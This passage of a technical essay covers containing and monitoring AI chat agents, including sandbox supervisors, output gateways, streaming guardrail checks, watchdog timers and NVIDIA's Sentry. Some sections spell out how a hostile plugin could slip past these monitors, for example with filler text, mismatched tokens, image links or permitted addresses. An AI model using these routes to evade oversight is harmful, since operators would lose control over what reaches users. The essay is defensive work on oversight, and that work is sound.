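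NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* sets out the current order of starting:

1. A driver prepares the container or virtual machine and an identity without administrator rights.
2. A small sandbox runtime starts inside it, and checks that it has no special privileges and that the kernel supports the required restrictions.
3. The supervisor verifies the boundary and permits the launch.
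4. A child process applies file restrictions and system-call filters to itself, and only then runs the agent.

Two kernel features provide those restrictions. Seccomp filters the system calls a process may make, and Landlock restricts the files it may open. Landlock (2025) notes that seccomp reduces the part of the kernel open to attack but cannot identify files, which is a reason to use both. OpenShell's filters block `ptrace` and other calls for reading or changing another process. If the kernel cannot enforce a basic set of Landlock rules, the sandbox does not start. By default, OpenShell applies the operator's additional file rules less strictly, and may skip unavailable paths and report the problem.

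With Docker, the agent's container has no network connection, only a private channel to the supervisor. The supervisor holds the real credentials, and the agent receives a placeholder that the supervisor replaces with the real key after a request passes its checks. A hostile plugin that reads all of the agent's memory therefore finds no real key, but it can still use the placeholder to make any request the policy allows.

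What the agent can still send depends on how the operator configures OpenShell. OpenShell denies all outbound connections by default, but the search plugin needs some to work. If the operator permits an address without adding rules for requests, the agent can send any web request to it. If the operator adds rules, OpenShell by default logs violations but still forwards the traffic. NVIDIA recommends testing the rules this way and then switching to enforcement. If the operator forgets to switch, OpenShell will keep forwarding requests that break the rules.

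A plugin running in NVIDIA's OpenShell could still send customer names to a permitted website. NVIDIA's security guide lists each permitted address as a possible route out for files, credentials and conversation history. The guide is therefore more accurate than NVIDIA's blog post about OpenShell, which claims that even a compromised agent cannot leak private data.

NVIDIA's essay also requires the system to switch to a safer, preapproved state when a control is missing or outdated. The earlier version of OpenShell kept its last valid configuration when it could not fetch a new one. That is safer than running without rules, but an operator who withdrew a permission during the failure could not rely on the change taking effect.

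Neither containers nor access rules like these can end a hang, so the builder of the chat service would still need a timer outside the sandbox.

### ward

The security company CrowdStrike uses AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in test systems, and treats them as untrusted code. Its *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven layers of control. The layer that confines individual processes is called ward. An unrestricted supervisor starts first and applies Landlock on Linux, or the equivalent Seatbelt on macOS, before any of the agent's code runs. After that, neither the agent nor its harness can widen the permissions. If the supervisor cannot load its configuration, it stops instead of starting the agent with an empty set of rules.

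All the agent's outbound traffic passes through a proxy in the supervisor. The proxy permits only listed domains and adds credentials to requests on the way out, so no keys enter the agent's process. It also looks up a website's numerical address once and connects only to that address. Otherwise a hostile site could pass the check with a harmless address and then switch to one inside the company's network. The agent can still reach the folders and addresses its task requires, which may include proprietary code or security research.

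CrowdStrike also limits each agent's total running time, and claims that this guarantees termination. The limit is a watchdog timer that the agent cannot reset, so a plugin cannot keep running by sending false signals. However, a limit long enough for a complete security test is far too long for a chat user whose answer has stopped, so the service needs a second, shorter timer that fires when progress stops.

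CrowdStrike reports that none of its attacking agents has escaped so far. This is weak evidence, because it is the vendor's own claim and comes without a number of runs or an outside test. The company also turns off some layers for some experiments, so an agent does not always face all seven layers. Its account of ward's limits is more useful. CrowdStrike says ward cannot withstand a kernel exploit, so it never uses ward alone and also runs the agents in containers inside dedicated virtual machines.

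The supervisor is a target in both designs because it has more rights than the agent and has to read whatever the agent sends. A bug in the code that interprets those requests could let a hostile plugin crash the supervisor or take it over. The more kinds of traffic the supervisor inspects, the harder it is to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. A builder can reduce the risk by putting the timer and the kill command in a small, separate process. That process needs a clock, a measure of progress and permission to write to the agent's control group, but it never has to interpret a web request.

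### What the supervisor cannot see

The usual objection to an outer monitor is that it has little information about the agent's intentions. NVIDIA partly agrees, calling the harness the "natural control point" for steering an agent because it has the context and the tools. OpenShell's supervisor gets more information by decrypting web traffic, so it can distinguish a request to read a record from a request to delete it. But it cannot determine whether the user asked for the deletion or a web page tricked the model into it, since both produce the same request.

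This is a good reason to keep the inner checks, but to treat their verdicts as advice that can only tighten what the supervisor allows. It matters less for the watchdog's own task, because processor use, the number of live processes and the time since the last token are all visible from outside and can be checked without judging intent.

### The shared kernel and virtual machines

A stronger objection is that the agent and the supervisor depend on the same kernel. In its documentation on sandboxing, Anthropic warns that a kernel vulnerability could in theory let a sandboxed process escape. It considers this risk acceptable for some uses, and otherwise recommends a separate virtual machine or gVisor, a program that handles most of a container's system calls itself so that few reach the real kernel. Even without an attack, if the kernel freezes, the supervisor freezes too, even if the builder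 has reserved memory and processor time for it.

A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. Code that takes over this kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the supervisor on the host. CrowdStrike adds that its staff can save a copy of a compromised machine, inspect it and return it to an earlier state.

Virtual machines also help with processes that a kill signal does not end at once. On Linux, a virtual machine normally appears to the host as one process. If a plugin inside it enters an uninterruptible wait for a file server, only the virtual machine's own kernel prevents the plugin from ending, so the supervisor can still kill the whole machine from the host. That kill is delayed only if the virtual machine's process is itself waiting for a failed disk on the host.

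Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, since each one has to load its own kernel. The builder also needs to check that the limits apply. According to the earlier OpenShell documentation, the virtual machine driver accepted processor and memory settings for an individual sandbox but ignored them, so the operator had to size the machines in the driver's own configuration. Even with the right settings, the supervisor runs on the host's kernel and hardware, so it stops if either fails.

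## Letting a gateway hold the user's connection, so that the stream can always be closed

If a thread is stuck in the kernel, its process's connections stay open even after a supervisor correctly sends the kill signal, and the user may be left looking at half a sentence. A program writes to and closes a network connection through an operating system object called a socket, so any program that holds the user's socket can end the stream at any moment. In the chat service, a gateway on another machine should therefore hold that socket, and neither the evaluation loop nor any plugin should have a copy.

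The browser connects to the gateway, which opens a second, inner connection to the loop. The loop writes its text to the inner connection, and the gateway copies it to the user. The gateway has its own processor, memory and clock, so it can close the user's connection even if the loop hangs. A hostile plugin that takes over the loop's connections gets only the inner one, so whatever it writes still has to pass through the gateway.

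The gateway has to be on the user's side of the loop. Many products sold as AI gateways sit on the other side, between the application and the company that runs the model. LangWatch's *Guardrails* documents one that checks the model's text on its way back to the application, so text that a plugin adds later never passes through it. The same mechanisms would still work on the user's side, and LangWatch describes them in unusual detail.

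### From the model to the screen

Between the model and the screen, a token waits in several buffers:

1. The model's server generates the token and sends it to the agent's machine. The kernel there keeps it in a receive buffer until the loop reads it.
2. The loop adds the token to its copy of the answer and writes it to the inner connection. The kernel keeps it in a send buffer until the gateway's machine confirms that it has arrived.
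3. The gateway reads the token into a queue in its own memory.
4. The gateway encrypts the token and writes it to the user's socket, which has another send buffer.
5. Servers along the way, such as a company's web proxy, may hold the token for a while.
6. The user's device receives the token, the browser assembles it into a complete message, and the page displays it.

The gateway's queue is the last place where the service can discard a specific piece of text, so the gateway should decide there what to release.

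The send buffer in step 4 can undermine that decision. Suppose each token travels in a 200-byte message and the stream carries 10,000 bytes a second. If the user's phone loses its signal, a 100,000-byte buffer fills with ten seconds of text. When the signal returns, the phone receives all of it, even if the gateway stopped forwarding in the meantime. Limiting the buffer to 10,000 bytes cuts the backlog to one second. The gateway then needs the same non-waiting writes as the supervisor, or one slow phone could block it.

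Some services also put a content delivery network, a group of rented servers close to the users, in front of their own machines. The network's servers then hold the user's connection. The builder has to check that these servers forward text as it arrives, and that they close the user's connection when the gateway closes its connection to them.

### Three rules for forwarding text

The simplest rule is to close the stream after a silence. The gateway restarts a timer whenever text arrives from the loop, and closes the user's connection if the timer runs out. This ends the silent hang, in which the search plugin waits forever for a website. The timeout is hard to choose because a healthy search can also take a while.

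A silence timer cannot detect a hung check, because tokens still arrive every 20 milliseconds in the unchecked stream and each one resets the timer. Even a one-second timer never counts down below 980 milliseconds.

Messages without visible text can also keep the timer from firing. Many chat services deliver answers as server-sent events, a format in which the server keeps a web response open and adds short text messages to it. WHATWG's *Server-sent events*, the part of the HTML standard that defines the format, suggests sending a comment line "every 15 seconds or so" because some old proxies drop quiet connections. Browsers ignore these comments. If a separate thread in the loop's process sends them, they continue after the loop has hung, and a 30-second timer that restarts on any incoming byte never fires. The gateway should therefore restart its timer only for visible text and send its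 own comments to the browser.

Under the lease rule, the gateway forwards text only while it has a valid lease from the monitor. The monitor renews the lease each time it finishes a check. If the monitor hangs, the renewals stop, the lease expires and the gateway closes the stream. The renewal has to come from the code that finishes the checks, because a separate timer thread in the monitor would keep renewing the lease while the checks hang, just as a background program can keep kicking a watchdog timer.

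Suppose a lease lasts one second from its arrival at the gateway, and a renewal takes 50 milliseconds to get there. In the worst case, the monitor hangs immediately after sending a renewal. The gateway then forwards unchecked text for 1.05 seconds, which at 50 tokens a second is 52.5, or about 53 tokens. In general, the exposure is

E = r × (L + d)

where r is the rate of the text in tokens per second, L the length of the lease and d the delay. A lease of 0.2 seconds would reduce the exposure to about 13 tokens, but any check that took longer than that would then end a healthy conversation.

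The formula assumes that text arrives at the speed the model generates it. A hostile plugin that writes directly to the inner connection could send a megabyte a second, or more than 150,000 words in 1.05 seconds. To keep the bound, the gateway has to limit how fast it forwards text.

A monitor can also renew every lease on time while falling behind, because a lease shows only that it is finishing checks. If a faster model generates 100 tokens a second and the monitor can check 80, the monitor is 600 tokens behind after 30 seconds.

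Approval by sequence number solves this problem. The gateway numbers each token as it arrives, keeps it in the queue and sends a copy to the monitor. The monitor replies with a number n to approve everything up to token n, and the gateway releases the text up to that point. If the monitor hangs or falls behind, the gateway holds the unapproved text. The gateway must number the tokens and send the monitor's copy itself, because if the loop did either, a hostile plugin could send the monitor a harmless token 7 and the gateway a different one.

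In one mode of its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft already reports how far its filter has fully checked an answer. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the field that gives this position, `check_offset`, which never decreases. Microsoft attaches it to text that it has already sent, but a gateway could use it to decide what to release. In Microsoft's example of a blocked answer, which contains song lyrics, `check_offset` is still at character 65 when the filter stops the stream, and the flagged passage extends to character 1,056. A gateway that released text only up to `check_offset` would have shown none of that passage. It would also need an explicit approval for the end of an answer, because in Microsoft's example of a harmless answer `check_offset` stops at 506, while the last filter result covers the text up to 571.

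| Rule | Silent hang | Unchecked stream | Hostile plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close after a silence | Closes the stream | Never closes it | The plugin can send filler text to keep the stream open |
| Forward only under a lease | Closes the stream only if renewals stop when there is no text to check | Lets through about 53 tokens, then closes it | The plugin's text reaches the user until the monitor objects |
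| Release only approved text | Leaves the stream open | Lets through nothing, but leaves the stream open | The plugin's text reaches the user only if the monitor approves it |

Silent hangs are difficult to handle with the lease because the monitor also has no text to check while the plugin searches the web. If the monitor renews the lease anyway, the gateway never detects a hang, and if it doesn't, every search longer than a second ends the conversation.

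The best combination for the chat service is approval by sequence number with two timers. One measures the time since the loop last sent text and closes the stream if the loop hangs. The other measures the age of the oldest token in the queue and closes the stream if the monitor hangs. The queue also needs a maximum length, or a plugin could fill the gateway's memory with text waiting for approval.

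### Checking text in chunks

Approval lets no unchecked token through, but it delays all the text. Most of the delay comes from collecting enough text to judge. Akka's *How do you apply a guardrail to a response* points out that a single token carries no meaning to evaluate. Monitors therefore check chunks of text, and if the model generates 50 tokens a second, a chunk of k tokens takes k/50 seconds to fill.

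NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for checking a model's inputs and outputs. By default, it checks output in chunks of 200 tokens and sends each chunk to the user before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. If `stream_first` is turned off, it checks each chunk before sending it. NVIDIA also suggests a low-latency configuration and a safety-first one.

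| NeMo Guardrails setting | Order | Time to fill a chunk | Tokens of a bad chunk that reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-latency, 50-token chunks | Send, then check | 1 second | Up to 50 |
| Default, 200-token chunks | Send, then check | 4 seconds | Up to 200 |
| 200-token chunks, `stream_first` off | Check, then send | 4 seconds | None |
| Safety-first, 300-token chunks | Check, then send | 6 seconds | None |

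With `stream_first` off, the user sees nothing until the first chunk has filled and been checked. If a check takes 0.3 seconds, the first words of an answer appear after 4.3 seconds with 200-token chunks. The end of the answer is hardly delayed, because the checks run while the model generates the next chunk. A 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to generate and is fully displayed after 12.3 seconds.

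NVIDIA writes that in this mode "the user never sees blocked content", which is slightly too strong. To catch violations that span two chunks, the library checks each new chunk together with the last 50 tokens of the previous one, which it has already released. If a chunk ends in the middle of a home address, the first half may pass as harmless and reach the user before the library blocks the second half.

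Approval by sequence number can close this gap. After checking tokens 1 to 200, the monitor approves only the first 150, and decides about the other 50 after checking the tokens that follow. This delays those 50 tokens by up to five seconds. Few users would notice, because the first 150 tokens are about 110 words, which take most people more than five seconds to read. The monitor can still miss a violation spread over several hundred tokens.

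Other companies offer the same choice with different defaults:

- OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* covers the company's guardrails library, which by default finishes every check before it shows any output. If the developer turns streaming on, the text goes to the user while the output checks run in parallel, and OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear". At 50 tokens a second, a check that takes two seconds exposes 100 tokens.
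- Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service holds back text by default until its filter has passed it. In the asynchronous mode, it sends text immediately and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation, which is roughly 250 tokens or five seconds of text.
- Amazon's Bedrock service also scans before sending by default, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains. Its asynchronous mode can block only the chunks after a violation. It cannot mask private details either, since masking has to happen before the text leaves.

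LangWatch's gateway checks each piece before sending it, but if no verdict arrives within 50 milliseconds, it sends the piece anyway. If the checking service hangs, every piece therefore reaches the user unchecked after a short pause. LangWatch argues that stalling a user's stream is worse than letting some text pass. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that requests also complete unfiltered if its filter is down or late, whereas Akka requires the opposite. The builder therefore needs to know both whether a product checks before sending and what it does when a check fails or times out.

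### How to close the stream

When the gateway stops an answer, it has to end the connection in a way the browser can process. A web server sends its status code before the first word of the answer, so the gateway cannot change a success code to an error code halfway through. It has to put the explanation for stopping in the stream.

With server-sent events, the gateway sends one last message with an error code and then ends the response. LangWatch's gateway sends an event named `error` with the code `stream_chunk_blocked`, closes the channel and discards anything that still arrives from the model. Two details of the format can cause trouble:

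- A blank line marks the end of each event. If the gateway has sent only part of an event when it stops, its error message becomes part of that event. It should therefore forward only complete events. If the connection breaks in the middle of one, the browser discards the incomplete event.
- Browsers use the name `error` for their own notice that a connection has failed. A page that listens for `error` gets both kinds and may confuse a safety stop with a network fault. A different name, such as `stopped`, avoids this.

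HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol, carries several streams over one connection. The gateway can end one stream in an orderly way by sending the error message and setting the END_STREAM flag on the last piece of data. It can also end the stream abruptly by sending an RST_STREAM message with an error code, after which it may not send anything more on that stream. The other streams continue in both cases, whereas closing the whole connection would also interrupt everything else the page is loading from the gateway.

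HTTP/2 lets a browser that has fallen behind pause the flow of data, but the gateway can still send RST_STREAM during the pause. RST_STREAM has to wait behind any text already in the send buffer, which is another reason to keep that buffer small.

WebSocket is a separate protocol that lets both sides send messages at any time. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) defines a Close frame, a short control message with a status code and an optional reason. The gateway can send this frame even between the parts of an unfinished message, and may send no data after it. The browser replies with its own Close frame, and the gateway then closes the underlying connection. The gateway must limit how long it waits for the reply, because the browser may delay it or may have lost its connection.

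Luka967's *websocket close codes* lists status code 1008 as the general code for a policy violation, and *WebSocket Close Codes* gives 4000 to 4999 as the range for an application's own codes. A builder could reserve one code for safety stops and another for hangs. The gateway should send the user an explanation as an ordinary message before the Close frame, because Fette and Melnikov forbid clients to show the frame's reason field to end users.

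All three methods can fail if the user's device has stopped receiving. The gateway can then reset the underlying TCP connection, which discards whatever is still in the gateway's send buffer. But the user gets no explanation, and the browser reports only code 1006 (abnormal closure) to a page that uses WebSocket. A sensible procedure is to stop forwarding immediately, try an orderly close for about half a second, and then reset. If the monitor finds a dangerous passage still in the send buffer, the gateway should reset at once.

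### Browsers that reconnect

Browsers automatically reopen a stream of server-sent events after it is closed. Under WHATWG's standard, the browser waits for a set time after the response ends and then requests the same address again. If the events had IDs, the browser includes the last one it received in the `Last-Event-ID` header, so that the server can continue from there.

Resuming a stream is useful after a network fault but harmful after a safety stop. Suppose the gateway stops an answer after token 300. A few seconds later, the browser requests the stream again and reports 300 as the last token it received. If the gateway passes this request to the loop, the user gets the rest of the answer that the monitor just stopped.

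The gateway therefore has to record the stop and refuse the new request by sending a response. If it drops the connection without one, the browser treats this as a network error and normally tries again. According to WHATWG, the browser stops reconnecting if it receives status 204 ("no content"), any other status that is neither 200 nor a redirect, or a response of the wrong content type.

Even a correct refusal stops only that one connection object in the page. The user can reload the page, and the page's code can open a new connection. The gateway should therefore record the stop under the conversation's identifier and check the record at every new request. The same record also protects WebSocket connections and ordinary streamed downloads. Browsers do not reopen these by themselves, but the code in many pages does.

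A large service runs several copies of its gateway, and the browser may reconnect to a different one. The copies therefore need a shared record of stops. The gateway should write to it before closing the stream, or the browser might reconnect through another copy before the stop is recorded. The write takes time and can fail, but the gateway can stop forwarding text without waiting for it. If a copy can't read the record, it should refuse the reconnection, because the stream may have been stopped.

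### What a close leaves running

Closing the stream does not remove text that the user has already seen. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* describes the default as "stream-then-regret" and notes that a user can read or screenshot a leaked phone number before the service withdraws it. The essay recommends designing the page so that it can remove a passage and show that it did, and Microsoft gives similar advice for its asynchronous mode. This is worth doing, but it depends on code in the user's browser, which the gateway does not control, and the user may already have acted on the text.

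Closing the connection does not stop the computation either. When the gateway closes the inner connection, the loop normally detects this the next time it reads from or writes to that connection, but a hung loop does neither. A plugin that is moving files or ordering goods when the connection closes will continue, and nobody will be watching the conversation any more. A check on the stream may never have examined those actions. LangWatch's stream check, for example, skips messages in which the model calls a tool.

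A full stop therefore has three steps:

1. **Close the stream.** The gateway stops forwarding, discards its queue, records the stop and closes the user's connection. This comes first because it takes only milliseconds and depends on no other machine, apart from the shared record.
2. **End the processes.** The gateway asks the supervisor on the agent's machine to kill the agent's control group. The gateway should also cancel any request that is still running at the model provider.
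3. **Revoke the credentials.** The service withdraws the keys and permissions that the agent was using. A plugin may have copied a key to another machine, where the supervisor cannot kill anything.

Each step needs a time limit, and the service should start the next step even if the previous one has not succeeded. For instance, if a process is stuck on a failed disk, revoking its credentials still prevents it from using them later. When the danger is an action, such as deleting a database, the gateway should send its request to the supervisor at the same time as it closes the stream.

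Revoking access often doesn't take effect immediately, because many services accept a signed access token until it expires, without asking its issuer whether it is still valid. Someone who copies a one-hour token just after it is issued can use it for almost the full hour, even if it is revoked a minute later. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay. The placeholder keys in NVIDIA's OpenShell avoid most of it, because the supervisor can stop inserting the real key.

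None of these steps undoes an action that has already taken effect. If the plugin sent an order to a shop one second before the stop, the shop will process it. The service needs a log of outgoing requests, kept outside the agent, so that someone can find the order and cancel it.

### Objections to the gateway

The most common complaint is the delay. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, describes Azure's default streaming as slow and "in big chunks", and passes on some users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter. Developers who switch get faster text, but it is no longer checked before it reaches the user. The page doesn't show how many developers do this, but it does show that delay can lead people to abandon a safe default.

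Smaller chunks are a better answer for many services, though they require more checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks for Bedrock's agents. That is about 12 tokens, which a model generates in a quarter of a second. A 600-token answer needs 3 checks with 200-token chunks and about 50 with 12-token chunks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes the same trade-off for its gateway, where a smaller buffer rejects bad text sooner but may require more calls to the checking service. Smaller chunks also make the checks less accurate. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that 128-token chunks can miss violations that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens would catch.

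The builder can combine the two by starting with a small chunk, so the first words appear quickly, and using larger chunks while the user reads. Services that mostly handle harmless material may reasonably accept a lease and its 53 tokens. For medical doses or private records, a few seconds of delay is the lesser harm.

A second worry is that the gateway becomes a single point of failure. If it crashes, every conversation passing through it ends. This is the better way for a watchdog to fail, because the operating system closes a crashed program's sockets and no unchecked text gets out, but it is still a serious fault in a service that people rely on. A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Two copies that failed independently would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year. In practice, the copies run the same software, so a wrong setting or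 a malformed message from a plugin can bring down both. The builder should keep the gateway small, strictly limit what it accepts, and update one copy at a time.

A frozen gateway is worse than a crashed one because it holds the sockets open. No text arrives, but the user's page keeps waiting, and nobody can close the stream from the server's side. The gateway therefore needs its own watchdog, and an ordinary watchdog timer that restarts the machine works well.

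The most serious objection is that text can reach the user without passing through the gateway. If the agent's machine accepts connections from the internet, a hostile plugin can serve text to the browser directly. It can also send an email or write to a shared document that the user has open. Even an approved answer can contain the address of an image on the attacker's server. The browser loads the image automatically, and the image can show any text.

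Each path around the gateway needs its own barrier. A firewall should let only the gateway connect to the agent's machine, and the supervisor should control all outgoing traffic, including email. The gateway can also send the browser a content security policy, which lists the addresses from which the page may load images and code. Anderson's requirement that the reference monitor always be invoked applies here unchanged. The gateway can guarantee a limit on what the user receives only if the builder has closed every route that avoids it. A new plugin that sends messages its own way can open another such route.

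## Putting the monitor on separate hardware

A gateway can always stop output to the user, but it depends on the supervisor to kill the agent. The supervisor cannot do this if the kernel has frozen or a hostile plugin controls the kernel. A monitor on separate hardware keeps running in both cases because it has its own processor and clock. It can stop the machine by resetting it or by cutting its power or network link.

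### The loss of Clementine

The Clementine spacecraft launched in January 1994, mapped the moon for two months and then left lunar orbit for the asteroid Geographos. *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) describes how it lost its fuel on the way. On 7 May, its Honeywell 1750 computer had an arithmetic error of a kind it had handled about 3,000 times before. This time the data it sent to Earth became nonsensical and then froze. Controllers spent 20 minutes sending software restart commands, none of which worked. A hardware reset, which does not depend on the software, finally did. By then Clementine was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute with almost no fuel left, apparently because the hung computer had switched on one or more thrusters.

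The designers had worried about a runaway thruster and had written a software timeout for it. Like the one-second timeout in the chat service's event loop, it failed because it depended on the software that had hung. The 1750 also had a hardware watchdog timer, but the project left it unused over the lead software designer's objections. Controllers on Earth therefore had to act as the watchdog, with a stop latency of more than 20 minutes. They had needed about 16 hardware resets earlier in the mission.

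Ganssle wrote this account 17 years later as a warning to other engineers, so details such as the designer's objection call for some caution. He adds that the software team doubted a simple timer would have caught the fault. A runaway program may still reset its timer by chance. Clementine is therefore good evidence against relying on a timeout inside the watched program, but weaker evidence that the unused timer would have saved the mission.

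### Watchdogs outside the chip

Most processors for embedded systems, the computers built into machines, have a watchdog timer on the same chip. Ganssle advises engineers to avoid these timers except in very cheap or harmless products, mainly because faulty software can often disable them. Some Texas Instruments controllers have a lock that protects the timer's settings, but a program can reopen it. Motorola's ColdFire chips are better because they accept the settings only once, but a program can still change the address where the processor restarts, so a reset may lead back into the faulty code.

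On-chip timers also usually share the processor's clock and stop if that clock fails. Some don't fully reset the processor. The one on Philips's XA chips seems only to send the program back to its starting point, leaving the rest of the processor in whatever state the fault produced.

An external watchdog is a separate chip connected to the processor's reset line. The UCC3946 from Texas Instruments does not use the processor's clock, so it can reset the hardware even when that clock has stopped. But it accepts any change on one input wire as a sign that the program is working, and a crashed program can produce such a change in many ways. Stricter chips also require the signal to arrive within a set time window.

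Ganssle tells designers to "assume runaway code runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity". In one of his examples, the code crashed in a gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays, and the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed code kept running and caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while a company vice president had his head in the path of the beam. The chat service could fail in the same way if the monitor reconnected the agent's machine as soon as heartbeats resumed, since a hostile plugin could send them. Only something outside the watched machine should therefore be able to lift a stop.

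### Cutting power or cutting the network

Many servers contain a small second computer, called a baseboard management controller, that can reset the main machine or turn it off. It has its own network connection and runs on standby power when the main machine is off. A watchdog on another machine can use it to stop every process on the server, even one stuck waiting for a failed disk. This also erases the memory that investigators might want to examine, and may leave files half written. Cutting only the server's network link preserves that evidence, but it doesn't stop a plugin from deleting local files.

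Neither method closes the machine's connections properly. When a process ends normally, the kernel notifies the other end of each connection. A machine without power sends nothing, and a machine without a network link cannot get the message out, so the program at the other end simply stops receiving data. Linux can test a silent connection, but only if the program enables the test, and by default the first test comes after two hours. The gateway in the chat service therefore still needs its timer for text from the loop, or the user could be left with half a sentence after the hardware cuts the power or the network link.

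### A computer on the network card

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with a complete computer on it. The card handles the traffic between the host (the machine that contains it) and the network, so it can inspect or block that traffic. InfoCity's *NVIDIA анонсировала BlueField-4* (2025) lists a 64-core processor, 128 GB of memory and a 512 GB disk for NVIDIA's BlueField-4. A monitor on this card doesn't compete with the agent for processor time or memory.

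An expansion card normally draws power from the server that holds it, and InfoCity's list includes no separate supply. A monitor on the card can therefore keep running if the host freezes, but not if the server's power supply fails. This is usually acceptable because the agent stops too. When power returns, however, the card must keep the network closed until the monitor is running, or the agent could start without one.

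NVIDIA argues that monitoring on the card continues even if an attacker controls the host, whereas ordinary security software shares the host's resources and can be disabled along with it. According to NVIDIA, an older BlueField tool, App Shield, can also isolate the whole machine if an attacker kills the security software on the host. A watchdog should work this way, so that losing one monitor is a reason to stop.

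### NVIDIA Sentry

Sentry, which NVIDIA (2026) presented in September, is a monitor for AI agents that runs on BlueField-4. It belongs to the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA describes as consisting of the OpenShell software and a reference design for the hardware. In October, NVIDIA announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), Vera Rubin systems run the models in this architecture, Vera processors run the agents inside OpenShell, and BlueField-4 runs Sentry. A later NVIDIA release describes OpenShell as part of both the platform and the architecture, so the October name did not replace the earlier one.

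It is less clear whether a builder can buy Sentry. In its October release, NVIDIA calls the reference architecture "now available" but gives neither a price nor a separate date for Sentry. A reference architecture is a plan for a complete system, and NVIDIA names Dell, Cisco, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among the companies building hardware with it. The September availability notice named OpenShell but not Sentry, and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* says that Sentry requires supported hardware. A builder can download OpenShell but would have to ask a manufacturer which systems come with a working Sentry.

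NVIDIA (2026) describes how Sentry handles an agent's traffic. In the chat service, the process would look like this:

1. The evaluation loop sends a request to the model. BlueField-4 is on the machine's only path to the model, so the request has to cross it.
2. DOCA Tower, a proxy built on the open-source program Envoy, inspects the request. It is a transparent proxy, meaning that traffic passes through it without the agent choosing to use it. It also inspects the model's reply.
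3. DOCA Argus reads parts of the host's memory to find out what is running there. Sentry can then compare the agent's container with an approved version.
4. The operator's rules determine whether the request may continue. Specialised AI models can also classify the text, either before it passes or in parallel.
5. If the agent tries to leave its permitted boundary, Sentry quarantines it.

Some of these details, including the comparison of containers and the use of AI models, come from an automatically generated summary above NVIDIA's post. NVIDIA warns that the summary may be incomplete.

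Argus can work while the host is frozen because a device in an expansion slot can read main memory without running any code on the host's processor. To interpret the raw bytes, the monitor has to know where the host's version of the kernel keeps its lists of processes and connections. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* says that Argus takes information only from kernel structures.

NVIDIA calls Sentry a watchdog, but describes it as responding to attempts to cross a boundary. The silent hang involves no such attempt, because the waiting plugin looks normal in the kernel's lists and sends no forbidden request. To detect this fault, Sentry would also need a rule that checks for a lack of progress.

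### Which path the quarantine cuts

NVIDIA's design centers on the connection between the agent and the model. Cutting it prevents the loop from getting any more output from the model, but it does not stop a plugin that is already running or close the user's stream. If the loop is holding a 200-token chunk when the connection is cut, it can still send that text for four seconds at 50 tokens a second. A hostile plugin can also write its own text without a model.

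A quarantine may cut more than this path, depending on how the builder has connected the machines.

| Connection | Does it cross the BlueField-4 in the agent's machine? | What happens if the device cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Loop to model | Yes, in NVIDIA's design | The loop gets no more model output, but running plugins continue |
| Plugins to websites and databases | Yes, if the machine has no other network link | Plugins can send nothing more, but can still change local files |
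| Loop to gateway | Yes, if the machine has no other network link | No new text reaches the gateway, but the gateway gets no closing message |
| Gateway to user | No, if the gateway is on another machine | The device cannot cut it, so the gateway has to close the stream |

The technology reseller WWT reports that in NVIDIA's large systems all Ethernet traffic between racks crosses a BlueField-4. Traffic over NVLink, which connects processors in a rack, and InfiniBand, which connects machines used for training, does not cross it. An agent's machine may also have a second network card. NVIDIA says its BlueField Astra product also gives the DPU control over NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network cards. A builder who uses other cards has to remove them or block them separately.

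The agent loop and its tools may also run on different machines. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents run the loop on one server and its sandboxes on others, according to NVIDIA's September release. If a BlueField-4 guards only a sandbox machine, a quarantine stops the tools from communicating, but the loop can still send text to the user.

The gateway therefore needs a way to detect a quarantine. Sentry could send it a message, but that message might get lost. A lease is safer because it expires when the device stops renewing it, which happens if the device quarantines the agent or fails. The builder would have to add this connection, since the gateway is part of the chat service, not Sentry.

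### What "within milliseconds" measures

NVIDIA claims that Sentry quarantines and stops an agent in milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, a 5-millisecond delay would let through at most one token. But the claim comes without test conditions, and it is unclear whether the time starts when the agent breaks a rule or when Sentry detects it. Help Net Security and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* both attribute the figure to NVIDIA, and neither cites an independent measurement.

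The delay between a violation and its detection can be long. A device that enforces a rule against a certain internet address can block it almost at once, because it needs only the first packet. A monitor that reads memory has to find the change first. If it scanned the kernel's lists once a second and then took 5 milliseconds to cut the connection, the stop latency could reach 1.005 seconds, even though the maker could truthfully advertise a 5-millisecond stop.

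Some findings may also have to leave the device before any action is taken. NVIDIA launched Argus for storage systems in May 2026, and Lockwood describes that version as reporting to an external security platform. The tools for file and network traffic can enforce a policy themselves. If Argus still works this way within Sentry, a violation that shows up only in memory will take longer to stop than one that shows up in traffic.

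NVIDIA says ServiceNow's AI Passport lets a company revoke an agent's access across software and hardware "within seconds". This is slower than the figure claimed for Sentry because the order has to reach several systems, while Sentry is one device blocking its own traffic. Builders who need to withdraw credentials to stop an agent fully should plan for the stop to take seconds.

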